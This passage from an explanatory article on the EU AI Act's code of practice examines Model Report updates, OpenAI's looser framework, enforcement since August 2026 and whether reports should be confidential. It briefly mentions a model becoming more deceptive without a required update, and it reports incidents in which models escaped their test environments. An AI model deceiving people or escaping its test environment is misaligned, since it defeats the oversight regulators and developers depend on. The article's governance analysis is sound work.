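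The allowance for "minor" increases could let risks grow unnoticed over a series of updates. Requiring a full assessment for newer reference models limits this, since a developer can't compare each update with the last one it exempted. But models that predate the code can serve as references without a Model Report, and the AI Office may know little about how their developers tested them.

Signatories must publish a shortened version of a Model Report, or of an update to it, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and can keep descriptions of results "high-level". A developer might reasonably conclude that its existing system card is enough, or that an update requires no publication.

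### Who signed, and how OpenAI applies the code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. DeepSeek was not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

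The Act also applies to companies that didn't sign the code. The European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the code. It also warns that they may get more requests for information, including about "modifications made to general-purpose AI models".

OpenAI describes its procedure in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it maintains under the code. A subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is legally the provider of its models in the EU, and that company's board oversees systemic risk there. The procedure follows the code in outline but is looser in several places:

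| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Give the AI Office an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| When no six-month update is needed | Capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and computing power "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Smaller tests between full assessments | Developers "will" run them at suitable points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
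| Deliberate changes | Finish the updated report before release | Update "as appropriate" after a risk assessment |
| Delivery to the AI Office | Within five business days | No deadline given |

Almost any retraining changes a model's capabilities slightly, so a retrained flagship would rarely qualify for this exception under the code's wording. OpenAI's wording adds "materially", so the company first decides whether the change is large enough to count. OpenAI also leaves out changes in the model's tendencies, so it could skip the update for a model that is more deceptive but no more capable.

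Like OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, describes the exception as "no material change" in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), though its summary includes tendencies. OpenAI's framework is also a summary, so the full internal version may contain the missing deadlines. The AI Office receives that version and can check whether it does, but outsiders can't.

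### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish a provider that ignored these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Enforcement against model providers began on schedule, but according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a separate package of amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

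The AI Office used its new powers within weeks to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's December 2026 analysis, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent testing and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

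The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the first set of requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, connects the requests to incidents in which models had escaped from their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

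A request for information is a preliminary step and doesn't show that a company broke the law. As described, neither set of requests focused on whether developers had updated their documents after changing a model. Questions about monitoring are closely related, because a developer that monitors a model properly should notice when its original assessment no longer applies. The AI Office could also ask for old versions of the documentation from the ten-year archive and compare them with new ones.

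The AI Office has other ways to learn of an undocumented update. Businesses that build on a model can file a formal complaint against its provider. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has also introduced an online complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts. An employee who knows that a developer shipped a risky update without revising its report could be more useful to the AI Office than any statistical test by outsiders.

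### Confidential or public reports?

The best reason for confidentiality is that some of the most useful information is dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive. A regulator needs to know how attackers might get around a safeguard and what the developer plans to build next. If developers had to publish this information, they would either help attackers and competitors or write too vaguely to teach anyone much. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

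Even if secrecy eases its worries about headlines, a developer may still hold information back from a regulator that can fine it 3% of its turnover. To reduce the fear of fines, the Commission may lower the fine for a company that has carried out commitments under the code, and the code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. It's too early to know whether this works.

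Public reports let people with different interests and expertise find problems. Anthropic stopped hiding its limits on Claude Fable 5 after researchers learned of them from the system card and objected. If Anthropic had disclosed the limits only to the AI Office, officials might have accepted them as a sensible precaution, and the researchers getting weaker answers wouldn't have known. Because OpenAI published its self-harm scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could work out the size of the decline themselves.

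A confidential system also needs a regulator with enough qualified staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office had exceptional staff but few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic risk rules, but each could submit several reports and updates a year. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own test environments, which would let it check some of the results.

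The code provides for some outside checking. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, unless equally safe models are available to them. The Future of Life Institute explains that signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and should normally let them publish within 30 business days. These rules provide part of the legal protection for outside testers that Abraham and Bucknall proposed. But evaluators have no right to see the Model Report, so they may not know which version the developer tested or which results it considered important.

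Signatories could fix part of this by publishing the changelog of each Model Report, with sensitive details removed. For example, an entry might give the date a developer updated its report and the reason, such as further training that had improved a named version's hacking ability. Outsiders would then know which version to retest, and the entry would be of little use to an attacker.
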